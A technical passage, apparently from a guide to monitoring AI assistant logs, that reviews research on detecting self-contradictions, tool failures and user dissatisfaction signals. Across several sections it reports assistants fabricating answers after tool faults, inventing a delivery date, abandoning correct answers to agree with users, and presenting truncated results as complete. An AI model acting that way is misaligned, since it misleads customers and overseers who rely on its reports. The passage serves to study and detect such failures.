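Welleck and colleagues counted two statements as contradictory if the same person was unlikely to say both. Under this loose definition, "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor", even though somebody could be both. A shop would want the stricter test that the statements can't both be true.

They also assumed that every contradiction involves only two sentences. Suppose an assistant says that a desk ships on Monday, that shipping takes two days, and that the desk will arrive on Friday. Any two of these statements are compatible, so a pairwise check would miss the contradiction.

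### How the false alarms add up

A conversation with 20 assistant replies contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Suppose the entailment model wrongly reports a conflict in 1 percent of compatible pairs. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound conversation would be

$$1 - 0.99^{190} \approx 0.85$$

A model that is right about 99 percent of compatible pairs would therefore flag about 85 percent of conversations that contain no contradictions. To flag only 5 percent, it could misjudge no more than about one compatible pair in 3,700. Splitting replies into claims makes the problem worse. At four claims per reply, the same conversation has 80 claims and about 3,000 pairs of claims from different replies.

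In practice, errors are not independent. One oddly worded reply may seem to contradict several others, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer conversations, so the true figure would probably be below 85 percent. But long conversations would still get more flags than short ones because they contain more pairs of replies, and a queue sorted by highest score would tend to put them at the top.

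The 85 percent accuracy that DECODE reported on chatbot conversations came from a test set in which half of the 764 conversations ended in a contradiction. Nie and colleagues then ran the same detector over all 8,933 chatbot statements in those conversations, of which 381 were contradictions. It caught 74 percent of them, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct. That implies a false-positive rate of about 10.5 percent per statement. With about 12 chatbot statements per conversation, and again assuming independence, roughly 70 percent of conversations without contradictions would get at least one false flag. Precision would probably be lower still in ordinary use, because the researchers had told some participants to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves.

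The detector was more useful for comparing chatbots. Its average score for each chatbot closely tracked how often people found contradictions in what it said (a correlation of 0.81). But the score becomes unreliable if developers also use the detector to choose replies. When Nie and colleagues used it to pick among candidate replies from a chatbot called BlenderBot, the share of replies it flagged fell from 29.0 to 1.1 percent, while the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8 to 25.6 percent.

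### What two sentences leave out

Some contradictions are visible only when the user's messages are included. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot what animals it likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it says it dislikes cats. Without the first question, "Dogs, cats" makes no claim. In another example, a chatbot says that it loves rice and later says only "I dislike!", which looks contradictory until one reads the user's question, which was about noodles.

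Before building their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each. About one reply in 55 contradicted something earlier in the conversation, and these cases made up 54 percent of the contradictions. Another 16 percent were within a single reply, as when a chatbot said it had no children, only a daughter. A program that compares only separate replies would miss these. In 18 percent the chatbot confused its role with the user's, and most of the rest conflicted with the time of day or with facts about the world.

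When the researchers reworded a question that the chatbot had already answered, EVA's new reply contradicted the conversation in 24 percent of cases and PLATO's in 21 percent. A customer who repeats a question, as the desk buyer did, may therefore give the software two signals, the repeated question and a contradictory reply. Both chatbots were small by current standards, so these rates don't show how often today's models contradict themselves.

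### Keeping a store of earlier claims

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) replaces the raw list of earlier statements with a running store of claims. The software splits each of the assistant's replies, in order, into claims. A language model then checks each claim against a reference document and the store. If neither supports the claim, another step labels it as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or experience, or an admission that the assistant does not know. The software adds supported claims and opinions to the store, but not claims that are contradicted or lack evidence.

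That last rule can hide contradictions. If the shop's rules don't cover free cancellation, the assistant's first statement lacks evidence, so the software doesn't store it and has no earlier claim to compare with the 15 percent fee. The software would still flag the first statement as unsupported, but under its default settings it could miss that the assistant had told the customer two different things.

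Lewis and colleagues tested the method on 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn and 250 in which nobody does. The dialogues came from *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024), which gathered contradictions that chatbots had actually produced. The researchers ran the pipeline with only the store, then added the full dialogue history, and also asked each model for a direct judgement as a plain LLM judge. The table shows F1 scores:

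| Model | Pipeline without history | Pipeline with history | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Adding the conversation history helped every model, mostly because they found contradictions they had missed. GPT-5's recall rose from 15.2 to 86.4 percent. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose brother lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another. Taken alone, the claims could be about two brothers and so might not conflict, but the conversation makes it clear that there is only one.

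F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either of them is low, but it can still make a poor detector look better than it is. On a test set that is half contradictions, a program that flags everything has 50 percent precision and 100 percent recall, which gives it an F1 of 66.7. The plain Llama judge scored 67.0 in nearly the same way, catching 94.4 percent of the contradictions with a precision of only 51.9 percent.

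GPT-5 did better as a plain judge than inside the pipeline because it raised fewer false alarms. Recall was almost the same (86.8 percent for the judge and 86.4 for the pipeline), but precision was 91.6 percent for the judge and 85.7 for the pipeline. The judge wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 consistent dialogues, and the pipeline about 36. One likely reason is that the pipeline checks claims one at a time, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Removing the store lowered the pipeline's F1 by only one point with GPT-5, compared with almost 23 points with DeepSeek-V3. Apparently, the store helps a weaker model find the relevant earlier statement, which a strong model can do without it.

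These scores are a poor guide to precision in a real log, where far fewer than half of replies contradict an earlier one. If one reply in 55 were a contradiction, as in Zheng and colleagues' early count, and both systems' error rates stayed the same, the plain GPT-5 judge would have a precision of about 17 percent and the pipeline about 10 percent. Reviewers using the plain judge would then find two-thirds more contradictions for the same amount of reading, even though the two systems' F1 scores differ by three points.

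Lewis and colleagues ran into the same problem when they chose conversations for people to label. To make sure the sample included contradictions, they picked 20 conversations in which the pipeline, running on DeepSeek-V3, had reported one. The annotators found only 8 contradicted claims among the 888 in the sample, so at least 12 of the 20 picks were false alarms.

### An entailment model, a judge, or both

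In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) combined an entailment model with an LLM judge to find contradictions in 50 invented legal documents about a fictional aerospace company. For each sentence, their software selects up to five others with similar content, which avoids most useless comparisons. The entailment model classifies those pairs. The judge, GPT-4o, then checks any pair that the entailment model labelled a contradiction or could not classify confidently.

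If the two models disagree, the hybrid follows the more confident one. The following results are for 100 pairs of passages from the same document:

| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 37.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o judge | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| Hybrid | 89.5 | 89.5 |

These percentages imply that 38 of the pairs were real contradictions and that the entailment model flagged 52 of the other 62. This false alarm rate is higher than it would be in a random sample, because the researchers collected only pairs that at least one detector had flagged, plus the contradictions they had planted. They left out compatible pairs that no detector flagged, as well as any accidental contradictions that all three missed. The comparison shows that a judge can filter out many of an entailment model's false alarms, but it doesn't give the precision or recall to expect on a new set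 of documents.

Finding contradictions between documents was harder. On 306 such pairs, the hybrid's precision fell to 66.1 percent and the entailment model's to 16.0 percent. A company would face a similar task in checking whether its assistant quotes different cancellation fees to different customers.

Even the hybrid made mistakes that a reader of the whole document might avoid. It flagged two passages as contradictory, one saying that summaries go to the opposing party automatically on submission and the other saying that two people must approve them before submission. Both can be true, since the approval comes first.

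Some language models don't make usable judges. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on chains of reasoning. Five instruction-tuned models scored zero at noticing contradictions, and two larger ones failed almost completely. They seemed to continue the chain as if nothing were wrong. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached the benchmark's 95 percent threshold.

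It helps to tell the judge what to look for. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four kinds of difficulty in long conversations, including staying consistent with their own earlier answers. LLM judges given the raw conversation agreed with human raters only 36 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 93 percent when people had written a specific yes-or-no question for each case, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contained nuts. But people can't write such questions for a log of new conversations, because they don't yet know what might go wrong in each one. A judge may also need to do more than search for opposite words, because some contradictions only change a qualifier. In an example from *RankJudge* (2026), "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors".

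### When the change is legitimate

An assistant should sometimes contradict what it said earlier. The customer may have changed the order, a new lookup may have returned a different delivery date, or the assistant may be correcting a mistake. Software that ignores these cases will flag correct responses.

Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, deal with changes that the user asks for. Their software stores the conversation as a graph of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. In their example, a user is launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and later asks the assistant to change it to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The graph now holds two slogans for one brand, which would normally count as a conflict. Write *H* for the earlier facts and *R* for the ones the user has just revised. The software compares new facts only with

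$$H \setminus R$$

that is, with the earlier facts minus the revised ones. It keeps the old slogan in the graph but leaves it out of the comparison.

The remaining comparisons use fixed rules. The software looks for a negation in only one of the two facts, for opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", and for different numbers attached to the same relation. It also checks whether a property can have several values at once, since a brand may have many customers but only one main slogan. The software uses a language model to extract the facts but not to judge the conflicts. In the researchers' test, the method cost 71 cents per 1,000 turns, compared with about 27 dollars for a GPT-4o judge that read the whole history.

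The software recognises a revision by the cue words "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead". A customer who writes "Actually, send it to my office" is revising a request without using any of them, while one who asks "Can I change the delivery date?" uses a cue word but hasn't changed anything. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) is about follow-ups that conflict with a user's earlier requirements without any explicit sign of revision. A list of cue words cannot catch these conflicts. Shil and Samui list misread revisions among the software's errors, and only one of their six diagnostic conversations tests the revision filter.

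In another of the six, the method is supposed to apply a penalty when "I wash dirty dishes" is followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor". Those statements don't conflict, so a reviewer who opened that conversation would find nothing to correct. The method's score for logical coherence therefore counts changes of subject along with contradictions.

New facts need different handling, because the user may not mention them. For a shop's assistant, the obvious approach is to record which tool result each statement relied on. Suppose the assistant gives Thursday as the date for an order and later says Friday. The software can skip the pair if a lookup between the two statements returned Friday, but the change is suspicious if there was no lookup. This works only if the trace includes the tool results, and the software would wrongly skip the pair if the lookup returned someone else's order.

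Self-corrections are the hardest to sort out. "I was wrong earlier, there is a 15 percent fee" is better than leaving the customer misinformed, although the company may still want to know about the first answer in case the customer acted on it. But a model can also abandon a correct answer because the user seems to disagree. In an example from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, a model's instructions for setting up an e-reader include registering it after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later asks whether all that remains after connecting is to choose a book. Most of the leading models the researchers tested agreed, dropping the registration step. An apology or a phrase like "you're right" could accompany either a correction or a new mistake, so software shouldn't use it to dismiss a flag.

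A fair test of a detector should include changes that look like contradictions but are fine. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for detecting when speakers reverse themselves, includes, for example, a person who says she would never move back to Europe and, thirteen sessions later, is applying for jobs in Stockholm. A detector could find this reversal by flagging every remark about Sweden, so the benchmark also measures how often detectors flag similar-looking remarks that involve no reversal.

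### Which statement is wrong?

When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. The contradiction doesn't show which, and both may be false. The desk order can't be both free to cancel and subject to a 15 percent cancellation fee, but if the real fee is 10 percent, both statements are false. A reviewer has to check the shop's terms to learn the actual fee.

When a model contradicts itself, the later statement is not necessarily more reliable, even if the model had more information by then. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions spread over several turns. Models that had at first declined to answer later accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at almost the same rate, as high as 50 percent, so a changed response was poor evidence that the new answer was right.

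Like resampling, a contradiction check misses a false statement that the model repeats, because the repetitions agree. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues held three-turn conversations with leading models on law, medicine, research and coding, and checked the sources the models cited. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later answers. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation that the model reads before each reply.

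Reviewers can miss contradictions too. When Mantravadi and colleagues asked people to assess documents with planted contradictions, they noticed them in only 43 percent of cases. A flag should therefore show the two statements side by side, along with what the customer said and the tools returned after the first statement and before the second. The reviewer can then check whether anything justified the change before looking up which statement, if either, was true.

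## What do tool errors reveal, and which ones stay hidden?

Checks for unsupported claims and contradictions have to interpret sentences. A failed tool call, such as the order lookup for the desk, is often easier to find because the outside software usually leaves an error message in the trace, although silent tool errors leave no message.

### Signals that need no model

Most tools that work over the web send a numeric status code with each reply. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s point to a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s point to a problem on the server. Software can read these codes and several other signals straight from the trace:

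| Signal | Example from the shop | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | The order database returns 503, "service unavailable" | The next attempt succeeds |
| Timeout | No reply arrives within 30 seconds | The assistant tells the customer and tries again later |
| Rejected arguments | The assistant sends a phone number as the order number | It corrects the mistake on the next call |
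| Empty result | A search for walnut desks returns nothing | The shop has no walnut desks |
| Identical repeated call | The assistant sends the same lookup four times | It is waiting for a payment to clear |
| Cycle between tools | Order lookup, stock lookup, order lookup, stock lookup | The customer asked about two orders |

The last two signals need a definition of a loop, and researchers have chosen different ones. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents (models that work through a task by calling tools), counts three or more consecutive turns with the same tool and exactly the same arguments. This pattern appeared in 12.4 percent of one model's samples. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the agent a reminder after five identical calls and stops the run after eight that fail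 in the same way. Reading the next page of a long file changes the arguments, so it ends a streak of identical calls.

*DeLoop* (2026) also requires the result to be the same. An assistant that looks up a parcel three times and gets a new location each time is not looping under this rule. *CANDID* (2026) checks whether the latest actions repeat in a cycle of two to four steps, such as alternating between two buttons. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) has a separate rule for an agent that gets the same error twice without really trying to recover in between.

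Runs in which an agent gets stuck in a loop often fail. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same situation. Repeated steps occurred in 44 of 134 runs on one set of tasks, 64 of 100 on a second and 51 of 100 on a third. The agent failed in 30, 61 and 44 of those runs, or 68, 95 and 86 percent. Because the other runs with repetition succeeded, the paper uses repetition to decide when to help the agent, not to label a run as failed.

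But a reviewer who reads only the conversations with loops will find many customers who got no answer and few who got an invented one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), four agents completed 2,100 runs with planted tool faults. An LLM judge compared each final answer with the known solution and graded it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) or an honest failure. For faults that no retry could fix, when an agent retried the same visibly failing call three or more times, 82.2 percent of runs ended in an honest failure and 7.0 percent in a fabrication. When it retried at most once, 20.7 percent ended in a fabrication.

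### An error message can mean that the tool worked

A search that returns nothing may have run correctly, even though the empty result looks like a failure in a log. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for LLM judges that look for faults in tests of AI agents. The judges are told to check whether the tool accepted the call, ran, and returned a result. If it did, they count the tool as having worked, even if the result explains why the requested operation was impossible.

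By that definition, a tool that returns "no results" or "record not found" is working, because the search or database query ran. A tool that rejects a malformed request is also working, since it is supposed to check its input. Clear failures include a refused connection, an unreachable service, a broken login system and a web address that no longer exists.

In a test of AI models, distinguishing broken tools from badly formed requests matters because only a broken tool makes a low score unfair. A shop should flag both kinds of error, because either can leave a customer without help. If its assistant mistypes an order number and gets "no such order", the customer goes without help even though the database is fine. The shop should use the distinction to decide whether to repair the database or the assistant.

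The distinction is hard to apply consistently. The judges' instructions treat "permission denied" from a command line as a sign that the tool worked, but the scoring guide that follows counts a single permission error, or any code in the 400s, as a clear failure. Many web services report a missing record with code 404, so the two rules can lead to opposite scores for the same reply.

Tool failure was also the category where the judges did worst. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.14. GPT-5.4 caught 74 percent of the traces that people had marked as tool failures and correctly left 89 percent of the others unflagged. Because real failures were rare, those scores imply that only about one in six of its flags was right. Mohl and colleagues suggest that the judges lacked context. Failed commands are common in such tests, and one benchmark deliberately leaves software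 packages uninstalled to see whether the agent can install them.

### Who was at fault, and did it matter?

A single trace can contain a tool error, an agent error and a recovery. In the desk conversation, the database timed out and the assistant invented a delivery date. If the assistant had tried again and received the actual date, the trace would still contain the timeout, but the customer would have lost only a few seconds.

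*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) studies agents that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. Its rules blame the tool if it returned wrong content, and the agent's reasoning if the agent chose the wrong tool, left out a condition attached to a value or finished without a cross-check. Software that applied these rules agreed with a human annotator on 24 of 27 traces. But most of those traces had no problem, and the software caught only three of the six that did.

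How often an agent recovers depends heavily on what went wrong. These are some of the results from Kaynar and colleagues, as percentages of runs:

| Planted fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result, no error message | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Item not found | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

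Treating every timeout as a failed conversation would have been wrong in 60 percent of these cases. The most dangerous fault produced no error message. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. The 38.3 percent figure may be too low for results that were really incomplete, because the planted fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

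A check for unsupported claims would probably pass the $32,000 figure, since it is the correct sum of the rows in the trace. Kaynar and colleagues ran into this problem with a monitoring program that checked answers against tool results and supervised the agent once an error appeared. The program reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent across all faults, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent for partial results. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault.

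### Loud and quiet failures

If agents commented on results that looked wrong, software could search their traces for those comments. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how often agents make such comments. The study compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one from each of three families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, share trading and file management.

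Each task ran without a fault and with each of four faults:

- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the tool disappears and the agent gets a message that it is unavailable.
- **Changed parameter:** the tool rejects an argument as unknown, as if someone had renamed it.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds but returns a plausible wrong value, for example a number 20 to 60 percent off or a list with an item missing.

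The first three faults are loud, meaning the agent receives an error message, and the last is quiet. Each trial had one planned fault, and later calls worked normally. Running every combination twice gave 1,440 trials, and another 480 tested a changed prompt on the Claude pair. In 226 of these 1,920 trials, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, which left 1,694 for analysis.

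An LLM judge then read one tool result and the agent's next message, and labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there was a fault. Its labels matched a person's on 85.9 percent of 92 trials.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
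| Sound result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three faults that produced error messages were within half a point of one another, although they require different responses. Whether an error message appeared evidently mattered more than the type of error.

The bottom row seriously limits the use of an agent's doubts as a signal. Suppose one tool result in 100 is silently wrong. At the rates in the table, a program that flagged every expression of doubt would catch 59 percent of the wrong results, but only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. The judge may have misread some agents as doubting sound results, but a more accurate judge would have to remove nearly all of those doubts to make the signal precise. The measure also misses agents that noticed a problem but didn't mention it.

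Reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered at about the same rate. Prompting agents to check every tool result made no measurable difference. Under silent corruption, detection went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated system with its state after the same model had done the task without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Recovery was 39.9 percent with a missing tool, but between 59 and 61 percent with each of the other faults, which is too close to 63.3 percent to show any harm. However, this comparison can miss harm from silent corruption, because a wrong value can change what the agent tells the user without changing anything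 in the system.

The study also shows that the number of loops flagged depends heavily on how a loop is defined. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, but with identical arguments in only 0.8 to 1.8 percent. A rule that requires identical arguments would miss nearly all of these repeated calls, while a rule that ignores arguments would flag many agents that were making a reasonable second or third attempt.

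### How many failures do error rules find?

In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often error messages alone reveal a problem in a failed trace. Their system at Huawei uses a language model once, in advance, to write rules that label suspicious tool outputs as warnings or errors. The rules then run on new traces without a model. They detected a problem in 25 of 44 failed traces from general tasks (56.8 percent) and in 9 of 29 from a simulated shop (31.0 percent).

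LLM judges that read a shortened trace along with the rules' output found problems in 95 to 100 percent of the first set and 72 to 90 percent of the second. But every trace in both sets was a failure, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. The experiment can't measure a false-positive rate, so we can't tell how much reading either method would save on ordinary traffic.

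The rules were also unreliable at locating the fault. In the traces they flagged, they pointed to within one step of 21 of the 46 failure points that people had marked in the first set, and 4 of the 11 in the second. Phan and colleagues explain that an agent may recover from an error that left a message, while an early misreading may not cause a visible error until many steps later.

### Learning what a normal reply looks like

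Some silent errors do leave traces, because the reply differs from the tool's usual replies. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, describe a program that learns these regularities from traces of successful runs. For the shop's order lookup, it might learn that:

- every reply contains a status and a price;
- the order number in the reply matches the one in the request;
- the price is above zero;
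- the status is one of a few words, such as "packed" or "shipped";
- the price with tax is always the same multiple of the price without it;
- the dispatch date is never later than the delivery date.

The program keeps a rule only if it held in every training example and there were enough examples. A rule that a value is positive needs at least three examples, and a fixed relation between two numbers needs at least four. The program doesn't use a language model. The second rule in the list would catch a reply with another customer's order. A reply with the right order number but last week's delivery date could still pass all six rules.

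In tests with planted silent errors, the program flagged 79.6 percent of the bad tool replies and 1.39 percent of the good ones. Those rates are per reply, and a conversation may contain many replies. In a separate test on 114 runs without planted faults, 14 (12 percent) had at least one false alarm.

Detection fell to about 46 percent on a second set of faults, which Panthi and Abdelfattah based on a published list of real incidents. The person who wrote these faults had not seen the types of rule the program uses. In one breakdown, the program caught 25 of 30 errors that showed up in structured values, such as an impossible number, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

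The program also flagged 0.80 percent of 53,078 recorded replies from 427 public tools, with the flags concentrated in 54 tools. Some flagged replies contained error pages but were marked as successful, and others were empty and lacked the usual fields. Nobody checked every flag, so 0.80 percent is not an error rate.

An independent test found a kind of error that this method almost never catches. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) requested filtered counts from 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. They deliberately made plausible mistakes, such as using a slightly wrong name for a filter, and 11 of the APIs had at least one silent failure. Many ignored the filter and returned the total with a success code, and one count was 691 times too large. A wrong count looks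 like any other count, and on faults of this general kind, the rules learned by Outcome Monitors fired in 3.5 percent of faulty runs and 6.2 percent of sound ones.

Dip and colleagues catch many of these errors by sending extra queries. Suppose the shop sells 40 desks, of which 12 are oak. If *N* is the number the database returns, then

$$N(\text{oak}) + N(\text{not oak}) = N(\text{all})$$

and a working database returns 12 + 28 = 40. If the database ignores the filter, it returns 40 for each query, and 40 + 40 is not 40. The check doesn't require anyone to know the true number of oak desks. It fails when an error preserves the sum. In one test, a search that also matched related word forms gave wrong counts in 32 of 36 tasks, and the check never fired.

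An LLM judge that received the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4 percent of faulty runs and 13.9 percent of sound ones. To collect this evidence reliably, a company has to run the queries during the conversation and save the answers in the trace, because the stock will have changed by the following week.

Even when the judge passed its warning to the agent, the agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4 percent of flagged runs. Without any safeguard, three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, also reported wrong counts in 59.0 to 89.4 percent of faulty runs.

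### Checking for steps that never happened

A missing tool call can be a useful signal. While preparing their datasheet system at the chipmaker Infineon, Ye and Lin found a model that gave correct values without opening the datasheet. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had accidentally blocked it from calling tools, so the model answered without them and invented the passages it cited. A test that compared only the values with the datasheet counted this as a success.

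They wrote two fixed rules for answers that pass such a test:

1. **Tool bypass:** flag the run if the agent made no call to navigate the datasheet.
2. **Verification skipped:** flag the run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never used the full-text search or the table reader.

The rules flagged none of the 207 sound runs and caught all 50 planted faults. Catching the faults was guaranteed, because the researchers planted them by removing the tools that the rules check for. The result on sound runs is better evidence, but those runs covered the same 25 values repeatedly. If each value is counted once, the data are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 11 percent.

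Both rules miss errors that come from reading the wrong document. Ye and Lin ran 100 trials in which the tools returned either nothing or pages from a different datasheet. Only eight runs produced an answer, and all eight answers were wrong. In six of them, the agent had accurately read the wrong datasheet. When asked for the operating temperature of a light sensor, Claude copied a row from the table for a motor driver. It had opened and searched a document, so neither rule would flag the answer.

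Searching the intended datasheet for the agent's quotation helps, but a missing quotation is also only a reason to review the run. In eleven runs with the wrong datasheet, the agent had saved a quotation. The search flagged all eleven because none of the quotations appeared in the intended datasheet, but in five of them the agent had properly declined to answer.

The shop could use the same kind of rule by flagging any delivery date that the assistant gives without a successful order lookup.

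### How a gap in the data becomes a confident claim

Many silent errors begin well before the model receives a result. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biological databases and research tools available through ToolUniverse, a collection that lets AI agents use scientific software. It defined a failure as silent when the call appears to succeed, the information is inadequate for the task, and nobody tells the agent or the user about the limitation.

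A database result reaches the agent through the database's API and a *wrapper*, a small program that ToolUniverse adds to translate between the API and the agent. Either can drop information. The researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases and traced 52 to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers. Relatively few began with the agent's misreading. In one case, the website of a database of antimicrobial molecules showed the predicted activity of each molecule, but the API left those fields out, so an agent would have no sign that the predictions existed.

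An agent can add to the damage by how it describes a tool's result. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent calls them "the records". The API's limit may be reasonable and each returned record may be correct, but the agent's wording implies that the list is complete. The researchers call this *silent amplification*. They observed that the agent generally disclosed loud failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a list might be cut short.

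The researchers used a language model to search documentation and bug reports for likely problems, then wrote tests aimed at them. The 91 failures in 198 cases therefore show where tool calls can fail silently, but the 46 percent rate doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary use.

If the tool reports how many records exist, software can catch some shortened lists by comparing that total with the number returned. If there is no total, a reply with exactly 1,000 records is suspicious, because limits tend to be round numbers. If neither check helps, a reviewer may have to query the database directly, since the agent's answer will match everything in the trace.

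## What do repeated questions and other user reactions show?

When a tool silently returns the wrong record, the assistant's answer may match everything in the trace. The customer may still notice the mistake, because they know which desk they ordered. Software can look for signs of this in the customer's next message without consulting a product page or the order database. The usual signs fall into five groups, and all of them can have innocent explanations:

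| Reaction | What the customer might write | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "So what do I pay if I cancel?" | They are asking about a second order |
| Correction | "No, I ordered the oak one" | They have mixed up two orders |
| Complaint | "This is useless" | They are angry with the courier |
| Request for clarification | "What does 'dispatched' mean?" | The answer was right and they want a detail |
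| Abandonment | "Never mind", or no further message | They have what they need |

### Finding a repeated question

The simplest check counts shared words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two messages, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the desk customer first asks, "What does it cost to cancel my order?" and then rewords it as "Is there a charge if I cancel?" The two versions share one of their 14 distinct words, an overlap of 0.07. A new question, "What does it cost to change my order?", shares seven of nine distinct words with the first, an overlap of 0.78. Any threshold between these values would flag the new question and miss the repeated one. Embeddings can capture the relation between "charge" and "cost", but they also place questions on the same topic close together, so the question about changing the order might still look like a repeat.

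Chen and colleagues compare nearby messages and also look for cue phrases, allowing for some typing errors. They group rephrasings, corrections and requests for clarification as "misalignment", and stress that this doesn't mean either side is wrong. According to its documentation, the software built on their work rates one or two misalignment signals in a conversation as mild, three or four as moderate, and five or more as severe. It also combines all the signals into a quality score from 0 to 100, even though Chen and colleagues say that signals are not quality scores. Misalignment lowers the score only when it exceeds 30 percent of the user's messages. The desk customer repeats a question in one message out of four, so the software could record the repeat but wouldn't lower the score for it.

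An LLM judge can compare what a user's messages ask for instead of how they are worded. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs, includes a prompt for judging whether a user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A message counts if it rewords the request, adds urgency, or reports that a suggested fix did not work. It doesn't count if it adds a requirement that changes the request, or new information that changes the underlying problem. The prompt also includes an instruction not to rely on the user's claim about how often they have asked.

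These rules deal with many innocent repeats. For example, a customer who asks for a shorter version of the assembly instructions is adding a requirement, even if the rest of the message is unchanged. "Has it shipped yet?" is harder to classify, because someone who asks on Monday and again on Wednesday is making the same request in the same words, but the answer may have changed. A threshold of three would also miss the desk customer, who asked about the cancellation cost only twice and had good reason to ask again.

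### A scoring rule with weights

Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that uses customers' reactions to find faulty documents and instructions behind an agent's mistakes. A language model reads the conversation, looks for eight kinds of signal and gives each one it finds a confidence between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each confidence by a fixed weight and keeps the highest result:

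$$c = \max_s \; w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s$$

It flags the conversation if *c* is at least 0.7. An actual tool failure, such as a timeout, triggers a flag whatever the confidence. For the other seven signals, the weights have these effects:

| Signal | Weight | Confidence needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Repair ("Let me rephrase"), repetition or request for clarification | 0.8 | 0.875 |
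| Negative sentiment, change of subject or abandonment | 0.5 | Cannot reach the threshold |

If the model is 90 percent confident that the desk customer has repeated a question, the score is 0.72 and the software flags the conversation. At 85 percent, the score is 0.68 and the software doesn't flag it. The rule takes the maximum rather than the sum, so several weak signals together can't trigger a flag. A customer who gets angry, changes the subject and then gives up scores at most 0.5.

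The treatment of abandonment is inconsistent. The detection prompt gives it a weight of 0.5, but the separate list of signals counts an abrupt end to a session as explicit dissatisfaction, which triggers a flag by itself. A company would have to choose between the two. Flagging every abrupt end could fill the review queue with sessions that users simply left, while the 0.5 weight would flag those sessions only if something else also went wrong.

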